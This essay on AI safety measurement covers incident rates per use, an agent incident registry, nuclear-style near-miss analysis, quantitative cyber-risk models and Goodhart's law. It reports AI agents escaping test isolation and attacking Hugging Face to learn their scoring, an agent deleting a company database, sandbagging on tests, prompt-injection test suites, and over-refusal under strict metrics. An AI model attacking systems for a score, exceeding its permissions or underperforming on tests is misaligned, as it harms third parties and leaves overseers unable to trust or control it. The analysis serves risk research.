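A database that always captures the same share of cases shows the right percentage change in cases, even if nobody knows the share. But suppose reported cases and use both triple, while the share reported may have changed by anything from halving to doubling. Harm per use could then be anywhere from half to twice what it was.

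Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals are in both. In principle, the same method could use the overlap between two incident databases to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 80 and they share 40, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. This assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. If both databases rely on the same newspapers, that assumption is false, and the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also leaves out incidents that nobody made public, because they can't appear in either database.

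Mengesha and colleagues also give a simple way to carry uncertainty through the calculation. For each quantity, the analyst chooses a factor *u* such that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate times *u*. The change in harm per use between two years depends on four quantities (harm and use in each year). If their errors are independent and each has the same factor *u*, the factor for the change is *u*². So if every quantity is uncertain by a factor of 2, estimated harm per use has to change more than fourfold before the analyst can be confident of the direction. This threshold is too high if the same bias affects both years, because the bias would partly cancel out.

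Their classification needs careful reading even when the estimates are good, because it labels a trend "mitigating" if exposure rises and harm per exposure falls. The trend under the invented chatbot policy would get this label even though 100 more people were harmed each year.

### Incidents per use of frontier AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, is the most ambitious attempt at a measure that adjusts for exposure. Trout and colleagues wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they combined several sources into two indices that both start at 1 in 2023.

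The incident index averages four series: entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on banned accounts, removed content and similar measures. The usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and companies' spending on AI models. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of the 2023 level (3.77 / 19.26).

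The fall did not depend on any single source. When Trout and colleagues removed one series at a time, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31%. When they removed up to two, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception, which they attribute partly to missing data for 2023, left out both the database and the lawsuits. These checks can't detect a bias that most of the series share.

The most important possible bias is a decline in reporting. If the share of incidents that became public had fallen by 80%, that alone would account for the whole improvement. Trout and colleagues suspect that, in the AI Incident Database, growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention. The companies' figures, however, may exaggerate incidents, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations and because the figures include harm that the company prevented. Nobody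 knows the net effect of these biases.

Use is hard to measure too. Newer models process much more text to answer the same question, and Google's figures include AI that runs automatically with ordinary searches. Both inflate use and make the ratio of incidents to use look lower. Trout and colleagues could make only one comparison within a single company, for OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%.

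Trout and colleagues describe the result as "directional but not definitive", and three yearly data points can hardly support a stronger conclusion. The fivefold improvement just passes the fourfold threshold above if every quantity is uncertain by a factor of 2, but falls well short of the ninefold change needed if the factor is 3. Even if the ratio is right, the result isn't evidence that total harm fell, because the incident index nearly quadrupled in two years.

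### What a registry of agent failures can show

AI agents are a harder case because the records mix actual harm with demonstrations by security researchers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a catalogue of 487 events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. The project's researchers work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

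| How the event became public | Records | Caused actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its discoverer or the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involved actual harm. This share depends on how much security researchers publish, so it does not estimate how often agent failures are harmful. If researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same few harmful cases among them, the share would have fallen to about 24% without any agent becoming safer.

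The registry's data could similarly mislead a regulator into concluding that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. Among cases where a generative AI system acted, actual harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But the records for assistants are mostly vulnerabilities and demonstrations, while those for fully autonomous agents include many more failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. They consider the data too sparse to support firm conclusions either way.

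Kumar and colleagues warn that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy." Safeguards that work rarely produce a public record, and 390 of the 487 records in their registry contain no information about whether a safeguard held. The registry is more useful for improving tests. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, involve an attacker who plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures that needed no attacker, such as an agent deleting a company's database, and InjecAgent would have missed all of them.

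### Do small harms predict catastrophes?

Even if a government could measure everyday AI harms perfectly, a fall in those harms would be evidence about catastrophes only if both had similar causes.

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured at least 170. BP had greatly improved personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, but had neglected process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted" its improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety (reported by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*).

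The injury rate was a good measure of injuries but failed as a proxy for explosions, because the measures that prevent falls do little to prevent explosions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, responded by urging BP to improve its incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators.

BP's mistake resembles an old idea in workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a pyramid and infer that reducing the less serious accidents will reduce the most serious ones. Defenders point out that luck often determines whether a falling tool hits someone's head or the floor. Critics reply that the ratio varies between hazards and that many disasters have causes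 that rarely produce minor injuries.

Both sides can be right about different accidents. Suppose a refinery has 190 falls and 10 process failures a year, and that one fall in 10,000 and one process failure in 100 leads to deaths. The expected number of fatal accidents is then 0.119 a year, with 0.019 from falls and 0.1 from process failures. If a safety campaign halves the falls, total accidents drop by 47.5%, from 200 to 105, but expected fatal accidents drop by only 8%, to 0.1095. A manager who tracked only total accidents would greatly overestimate how much the campaign reduced the risk of fatal accidents.

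If customer-service chatbots invented fewer refund policies, that would be little evidence about whether AI could help somebody build a biological weapon. The two risks may even move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues believe the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot's false refund promise in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, even though their measure of incidents per use fell. Small incidents are more informative if they share a mechanism with a possible catastrophe. For example, if agents often exceed their permissions in minor ways, they may also do so when the stakes are much higher.

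### Adding up near misses at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for relating near misses to disasters without assuming a fixed ratio between them. It started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. The programme focuses on damage to a reactor's core, which happens too rarely to track by counting. It works in four steps.

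1. Staff collect reports of equipment failures and other unusual events from power plants and inspectors.
2. They screen out the minor ones. Of 165 event reports that plants issued in 2024, staff screened out 141 and analysed 24, according to Hunter (2025) in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.
3. For each remaining event, they take the failures that occurred and trace them through a model of how accidents develop, as the NRC (1999) describes. The model gives the probability that further failures would have led to core damage.
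4. They classify the event as a *precursor* if this probability is at least one in a million, according to the NRC.

An analyst can then add the probabilities. Suppose that a year's three near misses had chances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 of becoming severe accidents. The sum is 0.0111, so if every year had similar near misses, the expected rate is about one severe accident every 90 years. The sum weights each near miss by how close it came to disaster, whereas a count would treat all three alike.

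A tenfold error can change the answer a lot or hardly at all, depending on which estimate is wrong.

| Error | Corrected sum |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0111 |
| The largest chance should be 0.1 | 0.1011 |
| The largest chance should be 0.001 | 0.0021 |
| The smallest chance should be 0.001 | 0.0120 |
| All three should be ten times as high | 0.1110 |

When the probabilities of near misses are added up, the most serious ones usually make up most of the total. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and 262 of them passed the threshold of a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. Three had a chance above one in ten, so they contribute at least 0.3 to the sum, while the 236 mildest precursors together contribute less than 0.15. Analysts would therefore use their time better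 by studying the three worst events closely than by making small improvements to hundreds of other estimates.

Counting precursors, such as near misses, can greatly shorten the wait for evidence about a policy. An analyst who counted only catastrophes would need about 2,000 years to detect that a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe had halved. But suppose the 1% comes from 100 independent near misses a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If a policy halves the number of near misses, an analyst who counts them will almost certainly notice within a year.

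This works only if she observes near misses equally well before and after the policy, and if each remains as dangerous as before. A policy that improved reporting could raise the count and look harmful. A policy that made accidents easier to stop partway might reduce risk without changing the count, so she would have to recalculate the probabilities. The sum also omits any route to disaster that has not yet produced a near miss.

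The programme was designed to estimate the combined risk from all operating American plants over a period, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). AI regulators would probably have to pool developers' data in the same way, because a single company may have too few serious near misses to show a trend.

### What would this require for AI?

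Srivastava and Sah (2026) outline a similar calculation for AI in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They multiply the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the average size of the harm. The second probability depends on how much the system can do without human approval. They suggest estimating it from things engineers can measure, such as how quickly staff detect a failure and stop the system.

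Srivastava and Sah's main example shows how difficult it is to find the numbers their formula needs. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm. They then solve 440 = *P* × 0.9 × 500 and conclude that the chance of failure, *P*, was about 98% each time the firm installed new software. But $440 million is the loss from one day, which doesn't show how likely the failure was. The formula needs the average loss over all the days when the firm installed software, including those when nothing went wrong. Srivastava and Sah state that the framework still needs testing on real data.

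The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a natural event for precursor analysis. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. For those four days, a serious AI incident was on the public record, but nobody had publicly attributed it to the right AI system.

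METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would be scored.

The attack was a real incident for Hugging Face and a near miss with respect to a more severe accident. To calculate how close it came, analysts would first have to specify that accident, perhaps using the Illinois Act's definition of a catastrophe. They would then need to model what else had to go wrong, such as the agents keeping their access after OpenAI discovered them, gaining control of something more dangerous than a website, and resisting shutdown.

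Nuclear engineers can base such models on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI researchers would have to use tests to estimate how often each safeguard fails, and these tests could have the same problems as other tests of AI models. They would also need detailed evidence about what happened in each incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs of agents' actions, system documentation and information about the tools agents used, because public databases rarely contain any of this.

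The largest uncertainty is probably whether the remaining safeguards would fail together. Suppose three safeguards remained between the attack and a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if there is also a 5% chance that one shared weakness would defeat all three, the total is about 0.051, or 51 times as high. The agents' ability to communicate despite their supposed isolation makes the independent figure hard to trust. The 700 agents should also count as one near miss, not 700, because they were working together.

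People would also disagree about what the agents' motive implies. If the agents only wanted to understand the scoring, they might have stopped once they did, and a catastrophe would have required a quite different goal. A pessimist could answer that hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for a test score, and that many goals might give agents a reason to seek unauthorized access. The logs can help show what the agents were trying to do in July, but not how often future agents would go further.

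With estimates this uncertain, a yearly sum for AI would mostly reflect experts' opinions about one or two events. Ranking near misses requires less precision, because the order is still correct if analysts' estimates are all ten times too high. A regulator could also compare events by how many independent safeguards remained when each one ended. An agent that breaks out of a test and meets a second barrier is less alarming than one that stops only because it has reached its goal.

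## How can an indicator be turned into an estimate of risk?

To estimate how much harm to expect from a test score or a count of near misses, an analyst needs a *quantitative risk model*, which breaks a route to harm into parts and puts a number on each. American nuclear regulators published the first large model of this kind, for reactor accidents, in 1975 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026), but models of harm from AI are much newer.

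Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 4 ransomware attacks a year, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. Of these attempts, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. An AI model then raises the success rate to 8%. Later, a law requires a safeguard that removes the AI's help from half of the attempts.

| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
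| No AI | 200 × 5% = 10 | $20 million |
| AI without the safeguard | 200 × 8% = 16 | $32 million |
| AI with the safeguard | 100 × 8% + 100 × 5% = 13 | $26 million |

The law saves $6 million a year, although risk is still $6 million above its starting level.

The safeguard affects only the AI's contribution to the loss. Halving the whole $32 million to $16 million would wrongly credit the safeguard with preventing attacks that never needed AI.

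### Choosing a limit and working backwards

A regulator can also start with an acceptable level of risk and calculate how strong the safeguards must be. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose doing this with three quantities:

- The *risk tolerance* is the level of risk that developers may not exceed, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.
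- A key risk indicator (KRI) has a threshold that signals when a model has become more dangerous, usually a score on a capability test.
- A key control indicator (KCI) has a threshold that safeguards must meet once the model crosses the KRI threshold.

In a fictional example, a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Its developer must then maintain a specified level of security, called the key control indicator (KCI) threshold, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer can't meet that threshold, it must stop development until it can.

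Any two of the three quantities determine the third. In the ransomware example, if the safeguard removes the AI's help from a share *s* of attempts, the expected loss in millions of dollars is

400 × [0.08(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s*] = 32 − 12*s*.

A tolerance of $26 million therefore requires *s* to be at least 50%. If a more capable model raised the success rate to 11%, the loss would be 44 − 24*s* million dollars, and the same tolerance would require *s* to be at least 75%. No safeguard of this kind could bring the loss below $20 million, because criminals caused that much without AI.

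KCIs can also measure how well a developer protects a model from theft, or how strong the evidence is that a dangerously capable model won't cause harm. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They report that in early 2025 no AI developer had explicitly stated a comparable limit. Their framework needs numerical links between capabilities and risk, which they acknowledge remain difficult to establish.

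### Six steps from a benchmark to a loss

Two companion papers from December 2025 try to supply those links. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cybercrime and espionage. The work has six steps.

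1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The researchers' categories allowed about 560 combinations. They modelled nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and favoured attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Build the chain of events. Risk depends on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers divide the attack itself into as many as 14 stages, using a standard catalogue of hackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK.
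3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without useful AI. The numbers come from crime statistics, case studies and reports by security companies, and an outside expert reviews each scenario.
4. Choose KRIs. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Map the KRIs to the factors in the model. For about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all the easier ones.
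6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a distribution of possible losses.

To test whether the expert reviewer in the third step would catch errors, the researchers secretly replaced 3 of the 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

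### How a Bayesian network connects the stages

The researchers represent each scenario as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity's probability depends on another's. Arrows run from the benchmark score to the factors that AI could change. The probability that an attack succeeds is

P(success | *B*) = P(*s*₁ | *B*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × P(*s*₃ | *s*₂, *B*) × …

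where *B* is the benchmark score and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are successes at each stage.

Suppose the invented ransomware attack has four stages. The attacker has a 50% chance of breaking in, then a 50% chance of running malicious software, a 40% chance of spreading through the network and a 50% chance of locking the files. Multiplying these gives the original 5%. If AI raises the chance of breaking in to 80% and changes nothing else, the product rises to 8%. The model shows where the AI helped, so a defender would know to focus on preventing break-ins.

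When the probabilities of passing each stage are multiplied together, each one has to assume success at the previous stage. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and always pass two stages, while the rest always fail both. Each stage has a 50% success rate overall, and the chance of passing both is also 50%. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 25%, half the true figure.

When an attacker can try several ways of breaking in, the network calculates the chance that at least one works. If two independent ways have success rates of 30% and 20%, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

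The networks still leave out some connections, such as the one between the number of attackers and the success rate. A higher success rate may attract more criminals. The networks also treat every stage as a complete success or a complete failure.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Nobody has measured most of the numbers that the fifth step requires, so the researchers asked experts. They used a version of the *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a traditional Delphi study, experts make private estimates and explain them, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. This reduces the pressure to agree with the most senior person, but it is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

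For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and benchmark task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Skilled forecasters then led an online discussion of the answers, and the experts made a second set of estimates in private.

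They did this for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario alone required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, because it had ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

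A computer combines the answers using a *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, calculates the total loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, but not the chance variation from year to year.

### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated risk. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. A hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised the estimated risk significantly further. In some scenarios, AI mainly allowed more attacks, while in others it made them more successful or more damaging.

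The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, where estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The baseline estimates often had long upper tails, and the language model tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges instead.

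A narrower range can reduce estimated risk even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the researchers use a distribution whose average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be from $1 million to $9 million. The average is (1 + 8 + 9)/6, or $3 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $2 million but gives a range of $1 million to $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. Estimated risk drops by a third, although the expert has given no reason to think attacks will do less damage.

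In the scenario that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Two gaps of that size would together make the total risk about 11 times lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

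The human experts' average was also above the 75th percentile of their own distribution, so a minority of very high values raised it greatly. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The study also can't yet show whether safeguards reduce risk. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because determined people can usually get around current safeguards. In the invented example, such a study would provide the $20 million and $32 million figures but not the $26 million. An analyst would still need to know how many attempts the safeguard affects and whether attackers switch to another AI model.

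### Does a benchmark score predict a success rate?

The method is weakest where it maps a benchmark score to what attackers can achieve. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data link the two. The benchmark is therefore an unvalidated proxy, and any defects in its scores carry over into the estimated loss.

The two benchmarks also cover some attacks poorly. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing, the scenario with the largest proportional increase. To estimate that increase, the language model had to infer how persuasive an AI would be from how well it solved technical problems.

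The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Many also seemed unsure how much to trust their own estimates. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as one would expect if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, with individual experts between 0.08 and 0.8. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, as if the AI's capability made no difference.

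Lorenz and Fritz provide better evidence about the simulated experts, though Fritz also co-wrote the cyber study. They gave panels of language models the results of several AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked them to predict a withheld result. On three benchmarks, two leading models' predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three, so the panels had relied on real information about the agents.

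This shows that language models can predict benchmark scores, but not that they can predict what criminals will do with an AI that gets those scores. The panels' forecasts were also overconfident, since the true result fell within their plausible ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Agreement with human experts does not show that a simulated panel's estimates are accurate either, because both may be wrong for the same reason. Disagreement can also be misleading. Lorenz and Fritz traced one gap between the human and simulated panels in the ransomware scenario to an ambiguous question. When they clarified the question and reran the simulated panel, its estimates were consistent with the human ones.

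### New models and new criminals

In principle, the mapping should work for new AI models, because the experts judged hypothetical systems and an analyst can insert a new model's score without consulting them again. But nobody appears to have published a re-test using 2026 models, and there are several reasons to expect problems.

The mapping only extends to the hardest task in the benchmark. When the researchers chose their inputs in October 2025, the best AI solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Once several models can solve every task, the mapping gives them the same risk estimate, even if one is much better at finding unknown vulnerabilities. New models may also solve hard tasks while failing easier ones, which makes it unclear where they belong on the scale.

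Predictions are likely to be least accurate for the most capable new models, which are also the ones that matter most. On one of Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks, the largest error came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A developer releasing the most capable model yet would need this kind of prediction.

Criminals and defenders change too. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to both lock and steal victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. A model of the older attack would include a stage that the group no longer needs. Murray and colleagues' scenarios also leave out any new defences that companies adopt in response to AI, which could make the estimates too high. The mapping from indicator to risk therefore assumes a stable relation between the two, the same assumption that makes surrogates hard to validate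 elsewhere.

### Who chooses the thresholds?

Even an accurate risk model cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related criticism of the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, which sorted AI models into safety levels based on evidence such as test results. The paper treats the framework as an attempt to measure something unobservable and identifies six problems. Quantitative risk models, which came later, solve only some of them.

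| Kasirzadeh's challenge | Would a quantitative risk model help? |
|---|---|
| Several AI models may cause a catastrophe together | Only if the scenario includes all of them |
| AI may contribute to a catastrophe indirectly | Only if somebody can describe the chain of events |
| The highest safety levels are open-ended | Partly, since a loss estimate needs no levels |
| Numerical thresholds lack a clear justification | For capability thresholds, but not for the tolerance |
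| Red-teaming cannot guarantee safety | No, because its errors enter the model |
| Developers need to be accountable for underrating danger | Slightly, since a written estimate is easier to check |

Anthropic's framework gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. That financial threshold is at least a hundred times the Illinois Act's $1 billion. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could argue for a higher threshold so that its AI system falls into a lower risk category and avoids stricter rules.

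In the fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the 60% score is a factual claim that a good risk model could support. Tolerating a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage is a judgement about what society should accept, and experts on hacking have no special authority to make it. A regulator therefore needs to justify the score and the tolerance separately.

Kasirzadeh's point about several models acting together is also serious. In the ransomware example, suppose one AI model raises the chance of breaking in from 50% to 80%, and another does the same for running malicious software. Either model alone would increase the expected loss from $20 million to $32 million. With both, the success rate would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12.8%, and the expected loss would be $51.2 million. If the tolerance were $35 million, each developer could test its own model and truthfully report that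 it was within the limit, even though the two models together would exceed it.

An expected loss can also hide how bad the worst case is. Ten attacks a year that cost $2 million each have the same expected loss as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $20 billion disaster, but few governments would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

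Adding up the nine scenarios does not give the total risk from AI-assisted hacking, because they cover a small part of what attackers might do, and a selection that favours common attacks will tend to miss new ones. Ziosi and colleagues think methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly because an AI system's capabilities depend on the tools that people connect to it.

### Are uncertain numbers better than none?

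Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers are useful even when they are wrong, because people can find and correct the error. Suppose researchers use a model to predict that AI will increase damage tenfold, but consistent yearly statistics show no change. They would then have to re-examine their assumptions. If they had only predicted a "significant" increase, they could defend their prediction against almost any result.

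Their own work makes at least one such prediction. One of the ransomware models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal files. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. The ambiguous question that Lorenz and Fritz found also supports the argument, since two panels that had only called the risk "high" would have appeared to agree.

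This argument works well for cybercrime, although the corrections may be slow and disputed. AI capabilities and criminal activity change at the same time, so an analyst who sees more attacks cannot easily tell how much AI contributed. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because a decade without one would be almost no evidence for or against a yearly estimate of 1 in 1,000. Critics could still examine the model's assumptions, but they couldn't test its estimate against what happens.

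One compromise is to use ranges that span factors of ten, as Wisakanto and colleagues do in a framework that Jackson and colleagues describe. This avoids false precision but could hide a worthwhile improvement. In the ransomware example, all three losses would fall in the range from $10 million to $100 million, so the law would appear to have had no effect.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

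Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's authority and causes harm. They have not yet tested it in depth on that risk, and it would lack several things that help when it is applied to cybercrime.

Researchers can estimate how AI changes the risk of ransomware by starting with past attacks, because people committed them before they had useful AI. Loss of control of AI has no such baseline, because without AI the risk is zero. Experts would have to estimate the whole risk instead of an increase, with no historical rate to keep their answers realistic.

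The chain of events is also less clear for AI than for cyberattacks, where security researchers have catalogued the stages of real attacks and most new attacks reuse them. Jackson and colleagues explain that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI, which people use in settings its developers never planned for. Their 2026 paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

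Finally, an AI system might deliberately perform badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In a loss-of-control scenario, the system being measured is also the source of the danger and could influence its own score, whereas a criminal has no influence over a model's Cybench score. Murray and colleagues point out that if tests understate capabilities, for this or any other reason, every estimate based on them will be too low.

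Even a modest chance that tests understate a model's abilities can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose a model's test results imply a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe if they are accurate, but there is a 10% chance that they badly understate its abilities, in which case the true figure is 1%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong. Halving the chance that the tests are wrong would reduce the estimate by almost half, while halving the 0.01% figure would reduce it by only about 4%.

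## What happens when people are judged by the indicator?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

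The law matters for AI policy because most indicators are easier to improve than the safety they are meant to measure. A proxy can fail even when nobody games it, as happened with the heart drugs, but it can fail in more ways once a licence or a fine depends on it.

### Four causes

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four causes, which often occur together.

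The simplest cause of misleading scores is selecting on noise. Systems with very high scores tend to be lucky as well as safe. Suppose a regulator fast-tracks AI systems that score about 90 on a safety test with an average of 60, and half of the variation in scores comes from luck. On new questions, those systems would average about 75. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as probably the easiest cause to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the test is can predict the drop.

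The relation between an indicator and risk may also hold only within the range where people observed it. For example, models that refuse a larger share of dangerous requests might cause fewer incidents when refusal rates are between 60% and 90%. If a regulator then demands 99.9%, developers could comply by making their models refuse ordinary medical and security questions too, and frustrated users could switch to models with no safeguards.

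Another mistake is to act on something that correlates with the outcome but does not cause it. For example, if careful developers tend to write long safety reports, a law requiring 200-page reports would not make careless developers more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in training. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no better.

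Finally, people may deliberately game the metric. A company judged by how many critical incidents it reports has a reason to interpret "critical" narrowly. A fresh set of test questions would correct for luck but not for this kind of gaming.

### When a stricter cut-off backfires

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show mathematically that the damage from selecting on a metric depends on how common very large errors are. They write the metric as

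*M* = *G* + ξ,

where *G* is the true goal, such as safety, and ξ is the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. The regulator sees only *M* and approves the systems with the highest values.

Suppose 1,000 systems have true safety levels spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test measures 990 of them exactly but gives the other ten an extra 10 points, for reasons unrelated to their safety.

| Systems approved | Average safety if the test is exact | Average safety with ten large errors |
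|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 500 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Top 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Top 10 | 9.95 | 5.0 |

Across all 1,000 systems, score and safety have a correlation of about 0.95. But the ten highest scores all belong to the ten misjudged systems, so the strictest regulator does no better than one who picks at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use *weak* Goodhart for cases where pushing the metric further is useless, and *strong* Goodhart for cases where it is harmful. If safety has a maximum, a system can pass a bar set above that maximum only if error raises its score. The effect of raising the bar further depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer.

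If errors are exponentially distributed, each one-point increase in the bar removes the same proportion of systems at every level of safety. The average safety of the systems that pass therefore stays constant as the bar rises, which is the weak form.

With a power-law distribution, very large errors are more common. If the probability density of an error *x* is proportional to *x*^(−β), the systems with true safety *g* that clear a high bar *m* have an average score of

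*m* + (*m* − *g*)/(β − 2).

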